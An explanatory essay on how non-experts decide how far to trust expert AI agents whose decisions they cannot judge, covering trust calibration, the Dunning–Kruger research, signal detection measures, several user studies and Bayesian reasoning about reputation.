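# How non-experts decide whether to trust an expert agent whose decisions they cannot judge

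## What does it mean to trust an expert agent to the right degree?

A patient describes three weeks of tiredness and joint pain to an AI system. The system answers that the most likely cause is an autoimmune disease, gives reasons and proposes a blood test. The patient has no medical training, so she cannot tell from the answer whether the diagnosis is good. She must still decide whether to ask for the test, see a doctor first or wait. People have long faced the same problem with doctors, lawyers and mechanics. Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) now study it with an artificial agent as the expert.

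An expert agent is an agent, usually an AI system, that is better at the task than its user. A novice is a user who lacks the domain knowledge to judge the agent's decisions, however much they know about AI. For example, an engineer who builds language models but has no medical training is a novice when using an agent that diagnoses disease.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a user's expectation that an agent will do a task well, in a situation where the user could be harmed if it doesn't. Reliance is the act of following the agent's advice or handing it the task. The distinction goes back to *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) describes as the most cited work on the subject. Lee and See found that earlier writers had used "trust" to mean a belief, an attitude,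 an intention or an act. They defined it as an attitude, which develops from beliefs and influences intentions and then behaviour.

Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or the effort outweighs the gain. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much. A patient who cannot get an appointment for a month is in that position. A questionnaire about trust therefore measures something different from a count of how often people follow advice. Yet researchers often measure appropriate trust and appropriate reliance in much the same way, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026).

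An agent's trustworthiness is how well it actually does the task, and a user's trust is calibrated when it matches that reliability. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the 1980s, when computer-based decision aids were spreading and early studies found that users accepted their advice even when it was plainly wrong. In 1987, Muir proposed a model of how people could calibrate their trust in such aids. In a passage quoted in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022), Muir wrote that the human supervisor must learn "to set his trust to a level corresponding to" the aid's trustworthiness, and then use the aid accordingly.

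Overtrust is trust above what the agent's reliability warrants, and undertrust is trust below it. Lee and See opened their review with accidents involving overtrust. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control as it crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned. As an example of undertrust, they described paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for tracking trust while people use an AI system, subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. A result above a chosen threshold counts as overtrust, a result below the negative of that threshold counts as undertrust, and anything in between counts as good calibration.

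### Why the right average is not enough

Suppose an agent handles two types of task, A and B, which come up equally often. It is right 80% of the time on A and 50% of the time on B, or 65% overall. The user, working alone, is right 60% of the time on either type. She knows the agent's overall accuracy and trusts it to be right 65% of the time on either type.

On average her trust is perfectly calibrated. Apply the subtraction to each type separately, though, and she undertrusts the agent by 15 points on every A and overtrusts it by 15 points on every B. The two errors cancel in the average, but they still affect her results:

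| What the user does | Correct on A | Correct on B | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the agent | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always follows the agent | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Follows the agent only on A | 80% | 60% | 70% |

A user who trusts the agent at 65% on every case, and correctly puts her own accuracy at 60%, does best to follow it every time. A user who trusts it at 80% on A and 50% on B has the same average trust but scores five points more by following it only on A. The two users differ in resolution, which is how well a user's trust separates the cases in which the agent is right from those in which it is wrong. Lee and See defined resolution as how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and called it poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. They used a separate term, specificity, for trust that attaches to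 one function of a system or to one moment in its use.

Task type is a coarse way of sorting cases. If the user could spot every mistake the agent made and substitute her own answer, and she were still right on 60% of those cases, she would score 92% on A and 80% on B, or 86% overall. A novice is unlikely to get close to that, because novices often miss an agent's errors.

Cancro and colleagues imagine an examiner at a parole hearing who disagrees with an AI system's recommendation. The examiner may know that the system scored 99% in testing, but that doesn't show whether this inmate is the one case in a hundred that the system gets wrong, or whether the case resembles the test cases at all. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, attribute part of the trouble with decision aids to the fact that operators learn only the overall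 reliability, which makes it impossible for them to decide case by case. An overall figure is still useful. In the example above, knowing it takes the user from 60% to 65%, and only the last five points cannot be gained this way.

The example also shows why a user with calibrated trust can still rely on an agent poorly. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By these definitions, the user who always follows the agent over-relies in 35 cases out of 100, although her average trust is exactly right. The user who follows it only on A over-relies in 10, but she also rejects some correct advice on B. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices as participants, so there is a fair amount of evidence about novices and much less that compares them with experts.

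### Where the idea stops working

All of this assumes that somebody can find out whether the agent was right, but Benk and Sokol argue that for many decisions nobody can. They describe a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about the path's length, but length was the wrong basis for choosing a path.

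Benk and Sokol accept calibration for what decision theorists call small worlds, problems in which one can list the options and the possible outcomes. They think researchers misapply it to large worlds, where goals and outcomes are partly unknown. They argue that a stricter formal model would not repair the concept, because such models work only once someone has settled what the problem is. Their objection is strongest for advice on treatment, where the patient's own aims help decide what counts as a good choice. It is weaker for diagnosis, because there is usually a fact about what is wrong with the patient, even if it takes months to emerge.

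They class following AI advice as delegation, a decision about how to decide. This account fits the novice well. The patient cannot choose between diagnoses on their merits, so she chooses whose diagnosis to accept.

### Opaque systems and opaque decisions

People call AI "opaque" in two senses that are easy to confuse. A large neural network is an opaque system because nobody, including its makers, can fully follow the arithmetic that produces its answers. In the second sense, a decision is opaque to a particular user if they cannot judge its quality by looking at it, even if it comes with reasons.

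A person may be able to judge a system's output or follow how the system works, but not both. A bilingual reader can judge a machine translation without knowing how the system works. A hospital might score a patient's risk with a points table printed on one sheet of paper, and the patient could check every addition without knowing whether the table awards the right points.

Explanations mostly deal with the opaque system. Cancro and colleagues cite one from a tool that predicts reoffending: if the defendant had been 29 instead of 26, the tool would have predicted no new offence. A reader learns from this where one of the tool's boundaries lies. But whether three years should make such a difference is a question about criminal behaviour, and a reader who cannot answer it has no better grounds than before for judging the prediction.

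Lee and See use "process" to mean how a system works, as a basis for trust. They held that operators tend to trust automation when they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem capable of achieving the operators' goals in the situation at hand. Muir's account, as Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) summarise it, also starts with understanding, in the form of an accurate mental model that lets the operator understand and predict the system. An explanation may be enough for an operator to understand the method, but judging whether it suits the situation takes knowledge of the domain. Early research on automation had already described operators who lacked that knowledge. Mehrotra and colleagues cite work by Knee and Schryver on machines that perform consistently at tasks their operators do not fully understand because they lack training or experience. Knee and Schryver warned of "blind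 reliance", in which the operator accepts the machine's actions without question.

An explanation can still help a novice when it includes something she knows about. If the system's reasons include a drug she knows the patient has never taken, she can catch the mistake without medical training. Opacity therefore comes in degrees, and the more the reasons overlap with what the user already knows, the less opacity remains after an explanation.

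### Direct evidence and secondary cues

Direct evidence is what the user can learn about an agent's skill from the content of its decisions. The patient's diagnosis would give a rheumatologist a good deal of direct evidence, but it gives the patient almost none. Secondary cues are any other signs of skill, such as a label on the product, its popularity, or the confidence or fluency of its answers. They also include reputation, which is what others are known to think of an agent or its maker.

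Research on AI often groups all of this together. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), which tests questionnaires about trust, uses the term "trustworthiness cue" for any information that can contribute to a person's assessment, including performance figures and documentation. This category is reasonable for a designer deciding what to display, but too broad for a novice, who can use only some of that information.

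A published accuracy figure counts as a secondary cue here because the patient takes it on the word of whoever ran the test instead of getting it from the diagnosis. "Secondary" describes where the information comes from, and a secondary cue may be excellent. Its worth depends on its cue validity, which is how strongly it goes together with real skill in a given setting. Lee and See mention engineers, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the role, without knowing any one engineer's ability. Someone who has never seen a structural calculation can drive over a bridge with well-calibrated trust, provided the licensing body is strict.

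A licence cannot supply resolution because it is the same for every decision the engineer makes, just as an AI system's brand or overall reputation is the same for every diagnosis it gives. Cues about the agent as a whole can at best bring the user's average trust to the right level, the 65% in the example. To reach 70%, she would need a cue that differs between A and B, such as a reputation for being good at A in particular. A cue that changes from answer to answer, such as stated confidence, could do even better if it were correlated with being right.

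### Who is in this position

Many people already trust AI systems on subjects where they would struggle to check the answer. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 about large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. On health, 66.9% said they trusted the accuracy of information from these models at least somewhat, including 18.0% who trusted it very much. On legal matters, the figures were 69.0% and 18.7%. Respondents trusted human experts more on both subjects.

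These numbers are probably too high for the country as a whole. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, an online platform that people join by choice, and 92.7% of their respondents had used a language model, compared with 58% in an Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite. Regular users in their sample were also far more likely to trust what the models produce. The survey did not measure how accurate the models were on the questions these people ask, so we can't tell from it whether 67% is too much trust or too little.

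Professionals can now be in something like the patient's position. The study behind Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), published in *Science* in October 2026, compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. The system started from a patient's first complaint and chose its questions and tests step by step. The physicians could consult reference materials. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83.2% correctly and the physicians 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency-department cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

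The system was wrong on 16.8% of the hard cases, so the physician can have been right where the system was wrong on at most 16.8% of them. Even at that maximum, the system would have been right where the physician was wrong on 63.9%. When exactly one of them has the right diagnosis, it is the system at least 79% of the time, so a generalist who always prefers her own diagnosis in these disagreements will usually reject the correct one.

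That does not make her a novice in the way the patient is. The study measured how often physicians found the diagnosis themselves, and recognising a good proposed diagnosis may well be easier than finding it. She can also spot some absurd answers at once. On the hardest cases, though, she may have much less direct evidence than her training usually gives her for deciding how far to trust the system.

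## Why can a novice not tell how good an expert agent is?

To judge whether an autoimmune disease is the most likely explanation for three weeks of tiredness and joint pain, a person has to know which other diseases cause those symptoms, how common they are and which findings would rule them out. Someone who knew all that could have made the diagnosis herself. The patient knows almost none of it, so she can neither make the diagnosis nor check it.

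The psychologist David Dunning argues in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2011) that, in many areas of life, judging an answer draws on the same expertise as producing a correct one, whether the answer is one's own or somebody else's. People with a poor grasp of grammar carry what he calls a double burden, because they write ungrammatical sentences and also fail to notice them when others write them.

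In some areas, a novice can judge an expert's work. Anyone can check that a completed sudoku obeys the rules, and a customer can test a locksmith's work by turning the key. Novices struggle to judge a diagnosis, a legal strategy or a quiet move in chess, where a bad decision can look just like a good one and the result comes late or never.

### Judging other people's work

Most research on the double burden concerns people who judge themselves, but trust in an expert depends on judging someone else. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested how well people judge others in the third of their four studies. Students took a grammar test, and several weeks later those who had scored in the top and bottom quarters each graded the tests of five other students. The bottom quarter graded less accurately than the top quarter, even though they had each student's complete answers,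 as a novice may have an agent's.

Students who score at the bottom of a grammar test still know a good deal of grammar, so they differ from better students in degree. The study does not show how someone with no knowledge of grammar would grade.

The errors a reader misses also don't affect her opinion of the work. Dunning describes an experiment in which psychology graduate students criticised the methods of four studies and then rated how well they had done. The researchers had planted different numbers of flaws in the studies. The students' ratings did not reflect how many flaws they had missed, and they rated their skills lower only after the researchers pointed those flaws out. Similarly, if a reader misses six errors in an AI system's report, it seems as sound to her as it would without them.

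A person may notice some kinds of error and miss others. In another study that Dunning cites, first-year nursing students were filmed dressing a wound and then watched the video with an instructor. They caught 92% of the errors the instructor saw in their use of gloves, but only 15% of those with swabs and 24% of those with cleaning solutions. A user may likewise be able to judge one part of an agent's answer but not another.

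Dunning calls the general problem the "flawed evaluator". In the abstract of a talk, Dunning applies the term to taking advice as well as to judging oneself, because people have to evaluate what others know despite gaps in their own knowledge. *On Identifying Human Capital*, a review of this research, adds that most people also fail to recognise superior ideas and genius in others. This matters for expert agents because an agent that is better than its user will sometimes propose things she would never have thought of, and she may take them for mistakes.

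### What the statistical critique leaves standing

The Dunning–Kruger effect is a famous but disputed claim about self-assessment. Participants in Kruger and Dunning's bottom quarter scored in the 12th percentile but grossly overestimated how well they had done. Critics reply that much of this pattern could be a statistical artifact. If a test score depends partly on skill and partly on luck, the bottom quarter will include some people who were unlucky, and they will seem to overestimate their scores even if they know their own skill perfectly. If people in general also rate themselves a little too highly, low scorers will look deluded even if they have as much insight as everyone else.

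An article in Fortune (2023) describes a test designed to avoid this problem. Ed Nuhfer and colleagues gave students 25 questions on scientific literacy and asked them to rate each answer as "nailed it", "not sure" or "no idea". In the bottom quarter, 16.5% significantly overestimated their ability, 3.9% significantly underestimated it, and nearly 80% were fairly accurate. Dunning still defends the effect. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026), he describes medical students who got Ds and Fs on an exam and thought they were getting a B or B minus.

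The critics question whether unskilled people know that they are unskilled, which matters less for trust in an agent than whether they can judge someone else's work. Kruger and Dunning's grading task measured how accurately people judged other students' tests. The bottom quarter did worse, and luck in the graders' own scores cannot explain why. If anything, luck would make the difference look smaller, because it puts some people who are good at grammar in the bottom group and some who are poor at it in the top group.

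Further evidence comes from studies that ask people which of their own answers are right. Dunning cites research on students, clinicians and bridge players in which strong performers told their good answers from their bad ones better than weak performers did, but also two studies that found no such difference. Because these studies ask about single answers, the critique of overall self-ratings applies less to them.

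If Nuhfer and colleagues are right, many novices know that they are novices. A patient who knows she cannot judge a diagnosis has a reason to look for other evidence instead of trusting her impression.

Whether a novice recognizes her own ignorance may depend on how much relevant information she has. Dunning suggests that people admit ignorance when they have nothing to draw on, which is why few would volunteer to perform heart surgery, but claim knowledge when they have enough fragments to form a plausible view. In surveys about a fictitious "agricultural trade act", 11% of respondents gave an opinion when they could answer "don't know", and about 36% did when they could not. An AI system that gives readable reasons with every answer may supply such fragments. An experimenter who demands a rating of every answer removes the option of saying "don't know".

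### How often a user approves good and bad decisions

Signal detection theory, a set of methods for measuring how well an observer tells a signal from noise, makes the failure precise. Let H be the share of an agent's correct decisions that a user approves, and F the share of its wrong decisions that she approves. Her ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If she approves both at the same rate, d′ is zero. A separate measure, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], captures her general readiness to approve. It is negative for someone who approves most things and positive for someone who rejects most things.

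Take the agent from the earlier example, which is right 65% of the time, and give it two users with invented approval rates:

| | Knowledgeable user | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Approves correct decisions (H) | 90% | 80% |
| Approves wrong decisions (F) | 30% | 75% |
| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | 1.81 | 0.17 |
| Chance that a decision she approves is right | 85% | 66% |
| Chance that a decision she rejects is right | 21% | 60% |

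The novice rejects more than a fifth of the agent's answers, so she isn't gullible, but she rejects right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. Her approval is therefore almost no evidence that an answer is right. Suppose the agent is right with probability p, and she approves right answers with probability H and wrong ones with probability F. By Bayes' rule, an answer she approves is right with probability pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]. When H equals F, this reduces to p, so she learns nothing from reading the answer and has to rely on whatever else she knows, such as the agent's reputation.

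Nearly equal rates also make it hard for her to tell an excellent agent from one that is wrong more than half the time. Suppose she estimates an agent's accuracy by the share of its decisions that look right to her, which is F + p(H − F). If the agent is right 47.5% of the time instead of 95%, this share drops from 87% to 59% for the knowledgeable user, but only from 80% to 77% for the novice.

When H and F are equal, the share she approves reflects only her own readiness to approve. She will overtrust a poor agent if she approves most things, and undertrust a good one if she is habitually suspicious. When H and F differ, she could in principle correct for this by solving the formula for p, but she would have to know both rates. Even then, with rates of 80% and 75%, an error of one percentage point in the share she approves would shift her estimate of the agent's accuracy by 20 points.

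### An insect classifier that was wrong half the time

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) reports the experiment closest to this situation. Participants saw 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label supposedly from an image classifier. Nineteen of the labels (47.5%) were right. The researchers included both easy and hard images so that novices would have some chance of catching errors.

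The researchers analysed data from 111 people. About half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the others knew little or nothing about it. Most of these novices were studying computing, so they may have known something about AI.

All participants saw the same images. In each group, about half saw all the correct labels first and then all the errors, and the rest saw the errors first. For every image, they rated their confidence that the label was correct. After every five images they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7, and at the end they estimated its accuracy.

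Order made a large difference to the experienced participants. Those who saw the errors first had lower average trust than any other group. Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lost it as the errors came, and 21 of those 28 people described this change in their own words. Among novices, order had no significant effect on average trust or on how much trust changed between the first and last ratings, even though the classifier they watched went from always right to always wrong, or the reverse. Novices overestimated its accuracy in both orders, and on a closing questionnaire they reported more trust than the experienced participants did.

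Nearly equal approval rates would produce this result. A user who sees the correct labels first approves them at rate H for 19 images, then approves the incorrect labels at rate F for 21. If H and F are close, she has no sign that anything has changed.

Nourani and colleagues offer the novices' inability to identify errors as one possible reason for the result, but they did not test that explanation separately. They could have tested it by comparing novices' confidence ratings for images with right and wrong labels, but they do not report that comparison. Novices may also have paid less attention, or computing students may have started with more faith in classifiers than entomologists did. The researchers could assign people to an order but not to a level of expertise, so the comparison between novices and experienced participants is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two orders.

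The explanations shown with the labels make the result harder to apply to real systems. Each image had a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that led to a classification. An entomologist on the team, not a classifier, made these maps by marking the features she would use to identify the animal, even when the label was wrong. Participants were instructed to consult the map if they did not recognise the animal, so a novice would often have seen a sensible map beside a wrong name. A real classifier that made a mistake might have highlighted a leaf in the background, which even a novice could find odd. The experiment probably made errors harder for novices to detect than they would be with such a classifier.

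The experienced participants were not well calibrated either. They had the knowledge to see the system improve, but most gave the improvement little weight. Of the 27 who began with 21 errors and then saw 19 correct labels in a row, only 8 reported a slight rise in trust, and 11 said they did not trust the system at all. One noticed that its accuracy "got much better towards the end" but had already given up on it.

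### When good play looks bad

A user can also misjudge an agent by rejecting good decisions, and people with more experience may be more prone to this mistake. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They can communicate only through a limited number of hints, and a perfect score is 25. Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two AI partners, without telling them which was which (*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, 2021). One partner, SmartBot, followed rules written by programmers. The other, Other-Play, had learned the game by reinforcement learning, or practice with rewards, using a method designed to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

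Participants' scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, yet they trusted SmartBot more, found it more reliable and thought it the better player. Their judgment of how well their partner was playing did not correlate significantly with the score. The highest score anyone achieved in a game with Other-Play was 24 points, and all three people who reached it expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

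Other-Play's moves were hard to interpret. Siu and colleagues note that some agents of this kind give a hint about colour to mean that the partner should discard the fifth card, a convention that people would not discover without long observation. One participant complained that after receiving a hint, the agent "just throws it away". Someone who judges moves by human conventions will disapprove of even a good move if it breaks them.

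The 10 participants who rated themselves least experienced at Hanabi judged the two partners, SmartBot and Other-Play, about equally. The 19 more experienced players rated SmartBot about the same as the novices did, but rated Other-Play much lower. They knew how people play Hanabi and could judge the partners by that standard, which Other-Play failed to meet even though it scored no worse than SmartBot.

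Their preference was partly reasonable. A hint that a partner cannot understand is partly a bad hint, so being readable is part of playing Hanabi well. Three games are also a noisy measure, because the cards dealt affect how many points are possible. But someone who scores twice as many points with one partner and still strongly prefers the other is not judging mainly by results. Judging this way would do more harm with a diagnosis, where the patient needs the right answer whether or not it resembles what a human doctor would say.

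### Does domain knowledge cure the problem?

If missing knowledge were the whole cause, people who knew more would trust more accurately. *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 529 people recruited online, and measured both claimed and actual knowledge because people do not always know how much they know. Participants played a game in which three diners repeatedly share a restaurant bill, and each orders either a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster. The other two diners were simulated, and the best order depended on how they responded to earlier orders. An on-screen adviser recommended a dish. Participants said in advance how familiar they were with similar games, and after some training they answered eleven questions about this one.

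People who claimed more familiarity did worse on the questions. They also reported more trust in the adviser but followed it less. Actual knowledge had no direct effect on trust or on following advice. Participants would have done better by following the adviser more often. They made the best choice in 59% of rounds, while the adviser's recommendation was best in 78% when it had no added errors and in 60% in the worst version.

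This does not show that deep expertise is useless, because understanding a game well enough to answer eleven questions after a short training session takes far less expertise than medical training provides. The link between claimed familiarity and trust may also come partly from people who give high ratings to everything, and so appear both familiar and trusting. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that some participants may have overstated their trust out of courtesy.

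In one version of the task in the same study, participants had to enter their own estimates of how the other diners behaved before the adviser would recommend anything. These participants followed the adviser less when it made more errors. In the automatic version, where errors were harder to notice, added errors did not reduce how much people followed it. Schaffer and colleagues had assigned people to the versions, so the difference came from the version rather than from who used it.

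*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 expert airport screeners, all certified, with 31 students who had never done the job. Both groups searched 265 X-ray images for guns and knives, and half of each group had an automated aid. The aid never missed a weapon, but it sometimes flagged a harmless bag or marked the wrong object. The researchers put its reliability at 75% but told participants only that it might sometimes fail.

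Screeners and students reported similar trust in the aid, 4.27 and 3.95 on a seven-point scale, but screeners agreed with it more often. They agreed with 76% of its alarms and 96% of its all-clears, while students agreed with 58% and 88%. Chavaillaz and colleagues note that the screeners' rates are close to the aid's reliability, which they give as 75% for alarms and 100% for all-clears. They suggest that experience helps people estimate how good the aid is.

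There is a simpler explanation. Most of the bags that the aid flagged did contain a weapon, so a screener who ignored it completely would still agree with many of its alarms, because she would find the weapons herself. The study's average values of d′ and c make it possible to work out roughly how well each group did with and without the aid:

| | Weapons found | Harmless bags stopped |
|---|---|---|
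| Screeners without the aid | 76% | 6% |
| Screeners with the aid | 84% | 9% |
| Students without the aid | 48% | 11% |
| Students with the aid | 67% | 15% |

Without the aid, screeners passed about 94% of harmless bags and students about 89%. The aided groups agreed with an all-clear at very similar rates, so this agreement need not involve trust. The screeners were much better at finding weapons, but it is unclear whether they were better at judging the aid. The agreement figures also leave out three screeners who worked without the aid's support throughout.

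The aid's all-clears were always right, but the students overruled about 12% of them because they did not know how good the aid was.

The *CRiDiT* testbed seems at first to give stronger evidence that domain knowledge helps people calibrate their trust. Fifteen people used a chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, over 144 recorded steps. By the testbed's measure, trust was well calibrated on 35 of 84 steps for people with a background in the field, and on 6 of 60 for people without one. Those without a background trusted the chatbot too much on 20 of 27 steps in finance and too little on 12 of 18 in law.

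Very little follows from this, because the 60 steps come from only seven people and the chatbot's trustworthiness score depended partly on an observer's judgements. That score also started from a general benchmark result high enough to class every participant as undertrusting before the first exchange. The developers present the results as a description of the tool, not of its users. In the logs, an observer recorded a drop in the system's quality 25 times, and in 16 of those cases the estimate of the user's trust did not change. This happened with experts as well as non-experts.

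A user who could recognise an error will still miss it if they don't look at the part of the work that contains it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend 30 minutes on a data science problem with an AI coding agent, GitHub Copilot running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left. Unless the user intervened, the agent would make up a label for leaving from some of the variables, then use the same variables to predict it, an error known as label leakage. A model built this way has a measured accuracy of about 90% or more, but the figure is meaningless because the inputs already contain the answer.

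Fifteen participants got as far as training a model. Four of the six experts (67%) and seven of the nine novices (78%) submitted a model with label leakage without noticing. The groups were so small that the two rates would have been equal if one of those seven novices had noticed. Ma and colleagues also classified people as experts by self-reported experience and confidence, and the restaurant game gives some reason to doubt such reports.

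The experts' advantage was clearer in other results. Only two participants recognised the leakage or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists. When the researchers asked participants to explain what they had built, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero, after leaving most of the work to the agent. One of them handed it to three subagents, read none of the intermediate steps and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

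A decision that nobody examines counts as approved in the approval rate. Suppose the knowledgeable user in the earlier table checks only one decision in three and lets the rest through. She then approves 97% of the agent's correct decisions and 77% of its wrong ones. Of the decisions she approves, 70% are right, compared with 85% if she checked them all and 66% for the novice.

Checking does not always help, either. In a separate exercise without AI, Ma and colleagues gave the same professionals a finished analysis with planted errors. About 70% objected that it left out people who did not use the tool under study. Nobody noticed that the text discussed the meaning of a negative correlation although the correlations were practically zero, which readers could catch only by comparing the text with the numbers. On the main task, participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI with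 such work finished more confident in their submissions, but their work was no more valid.

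## How much weight should reputation get when a decision cannot be read?

A novice approves an agent's right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so she learns little about its skill from reading them. She may still know its reputation. We can use probability theory to work out how much she should rely on that reputation, which is a separate question from how much people actually rely on reputation.

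### Five approved decisions

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent is either good or mediocre, and its user starts out thinking both equally likely. The agent has a strong reputation, as do 60% of good agents and 20% of mediocre ones, so the odds that it is good rise to 3 to 1. The user then reads five of the agent's decisions and approves them all. A knowledgeable user approves 90% of a good agent's decisions and 30% of a mediocre agent's, while a novice approves 60% and 55% respectively.

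By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the agent is good than if it is mediocre:

odds that the agent is good = starting odds × 3 × (approval rate if good ÷ approval rate if mediocre)⁵

The starting odds are 1 to 1. Each approval by the knowledgeable user multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.30, or 3, and each approval by the novice multiplies them by 0.60 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.09. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so one can calculate reputation's share of the total evidence.

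| | Knowledgeable user | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Odds from reputation alone | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Odds from five approvals alone | 243 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Combined odds | 729 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |
| Reputation's share of the log evidence | 17% | 72% |
| Chance the agent is good, without reputation | 99.6% | 61% |
| Chance the agent is good, with reputation | 99.9% | 82% |

Reputation multiplies the odds by 3 for both users, so it is equally strong evidence for each. It makes up a larger share of the novice's total only because she has so little other evidence.

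The example overstates how much the novice learns from reading decisions, because she would rarely approve five in a row. On average she approves three in five from a good agent, and three approvals with two rejections leave the odds at 1.03 to 1. She would have to read about 216 decisions by a good agent, on average, to get evidence as strong as its reputation that the agent is good, while the knowledgeable user would need to read one or two.

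A rejection also counts for more when it comes from the knowledgeable user. One rejection from that user favours "mediocre" by 7 to 1, which more than cancels the reputation, while the novice would have to reject ten decisions in a row to cancel it. The novice may therefore be reasoning correctly if she keeps trusting a well-regarded agent after several answers that look wrong to her.

The calculation assumes that reputation does not affect what the user approves. If a famous name makes her more willing to approve an answer, her five approvals partly reflect the reputation, so she counts it twice.

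### Two meanings of "more weight"

A different model gives what looks like a different answer. Suppose the user wants to estimate the agent's skill on a scale from 0 to 100. Its reputation suggests one figure, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 points. Her own reading suggests another, with a typical error of 1 point if she is knowledgeable and 4 if she is a novice. If the errors are independent and follow the normal curve, and she has no prior opinion, her best estimate is a weighted average of the two figures. Each weight is proportional to one over the squared error, so with σ as the error of her own reading,

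weight on reputation = (1/2²) ÷ (1/2² + 1/σ²).

The weight on reputation comes to 0.2 for the knowledgeable user and 0.8 for the novice. If the figure suggested by reputation rises by 10 points, the knowledgeable user's estimate rises by 2 points and the novice's by 8.

In this model, the effect of reputation is larger for a novice, whereas in the first model it was 3 to 1 for everyone. Both models follow Bayes' rule. The reputation term, 1/2², is the same for both users, but this model takes an average, which divides that term by the total amount of evidence, and that total is smaller for a novice. The first model adds log odds, so it doesn't divide by the total.

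"More weight" can therefore mean that reputation makes up a larger share of the user's evidence, or that her judgment moves further when the reputation changes. The novice gives reputation more weight in both senses in the averaging model, but only in the first sense in the odds model. A prior opinion narrows the gap between the two users' weights because it gives both of them something else to rely on. With a prior whose typical error is 2 points, the weight on reputation becomes 0.44 for the novice and 0.17 for the other user.

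The difference can also depend on how a researcher records trust. After five approvals, reputation raises the novice's estimate of the chance that the agent is good by 22 percentage points and the knowledgeable user's by less than one. After one approval and one rejection, it raises the novice's estimate from 49% to 74% and the knowledgeable user's from 30% to 56%, so the increases are about the same size. A researcher who asked for percentages could therefore find that reputation affected the two users very differently or almost equally, even though both reasoned perfectly and reputation tripled the odds in each case.

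### How a novice could find out what a reputation is worth

The example assumed that reputation was worth 3 to 1. A real novice has to find out the cue validity of reputation, and she can't do this by checking whether agents with better reputations make better decisions, because she can't judge the decisions.

Philosophers call a version of this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two supposed experts who disagree. He distinguishes being an expert from being a "reputational expert", someone widely believed to be one, and lists five sources of evidence that a novice could use without becoming an expert.

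A non-expert can listen to two experts argue. Many of their premises will be "esoteric", meaning she cannot tell whether they are true, and she will struggle to judge how well they support the conclusion. But she may notice that one expert rebuts every point the other makes and never gets a rebuttal in return. Goldman thinks this is some sign of greater expertise. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

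A non-expert can also count how many other experts take each side, but those experts may not have reached their opinions independently. If all of a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their number adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

The novice can also look at how other experts rate the two, including any degrees and licences. Goldman treats this as a further kind of agreement, because established experts certify people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider fundamental. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the field that awards it. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically doubtful even though the profession valued credentials highly.

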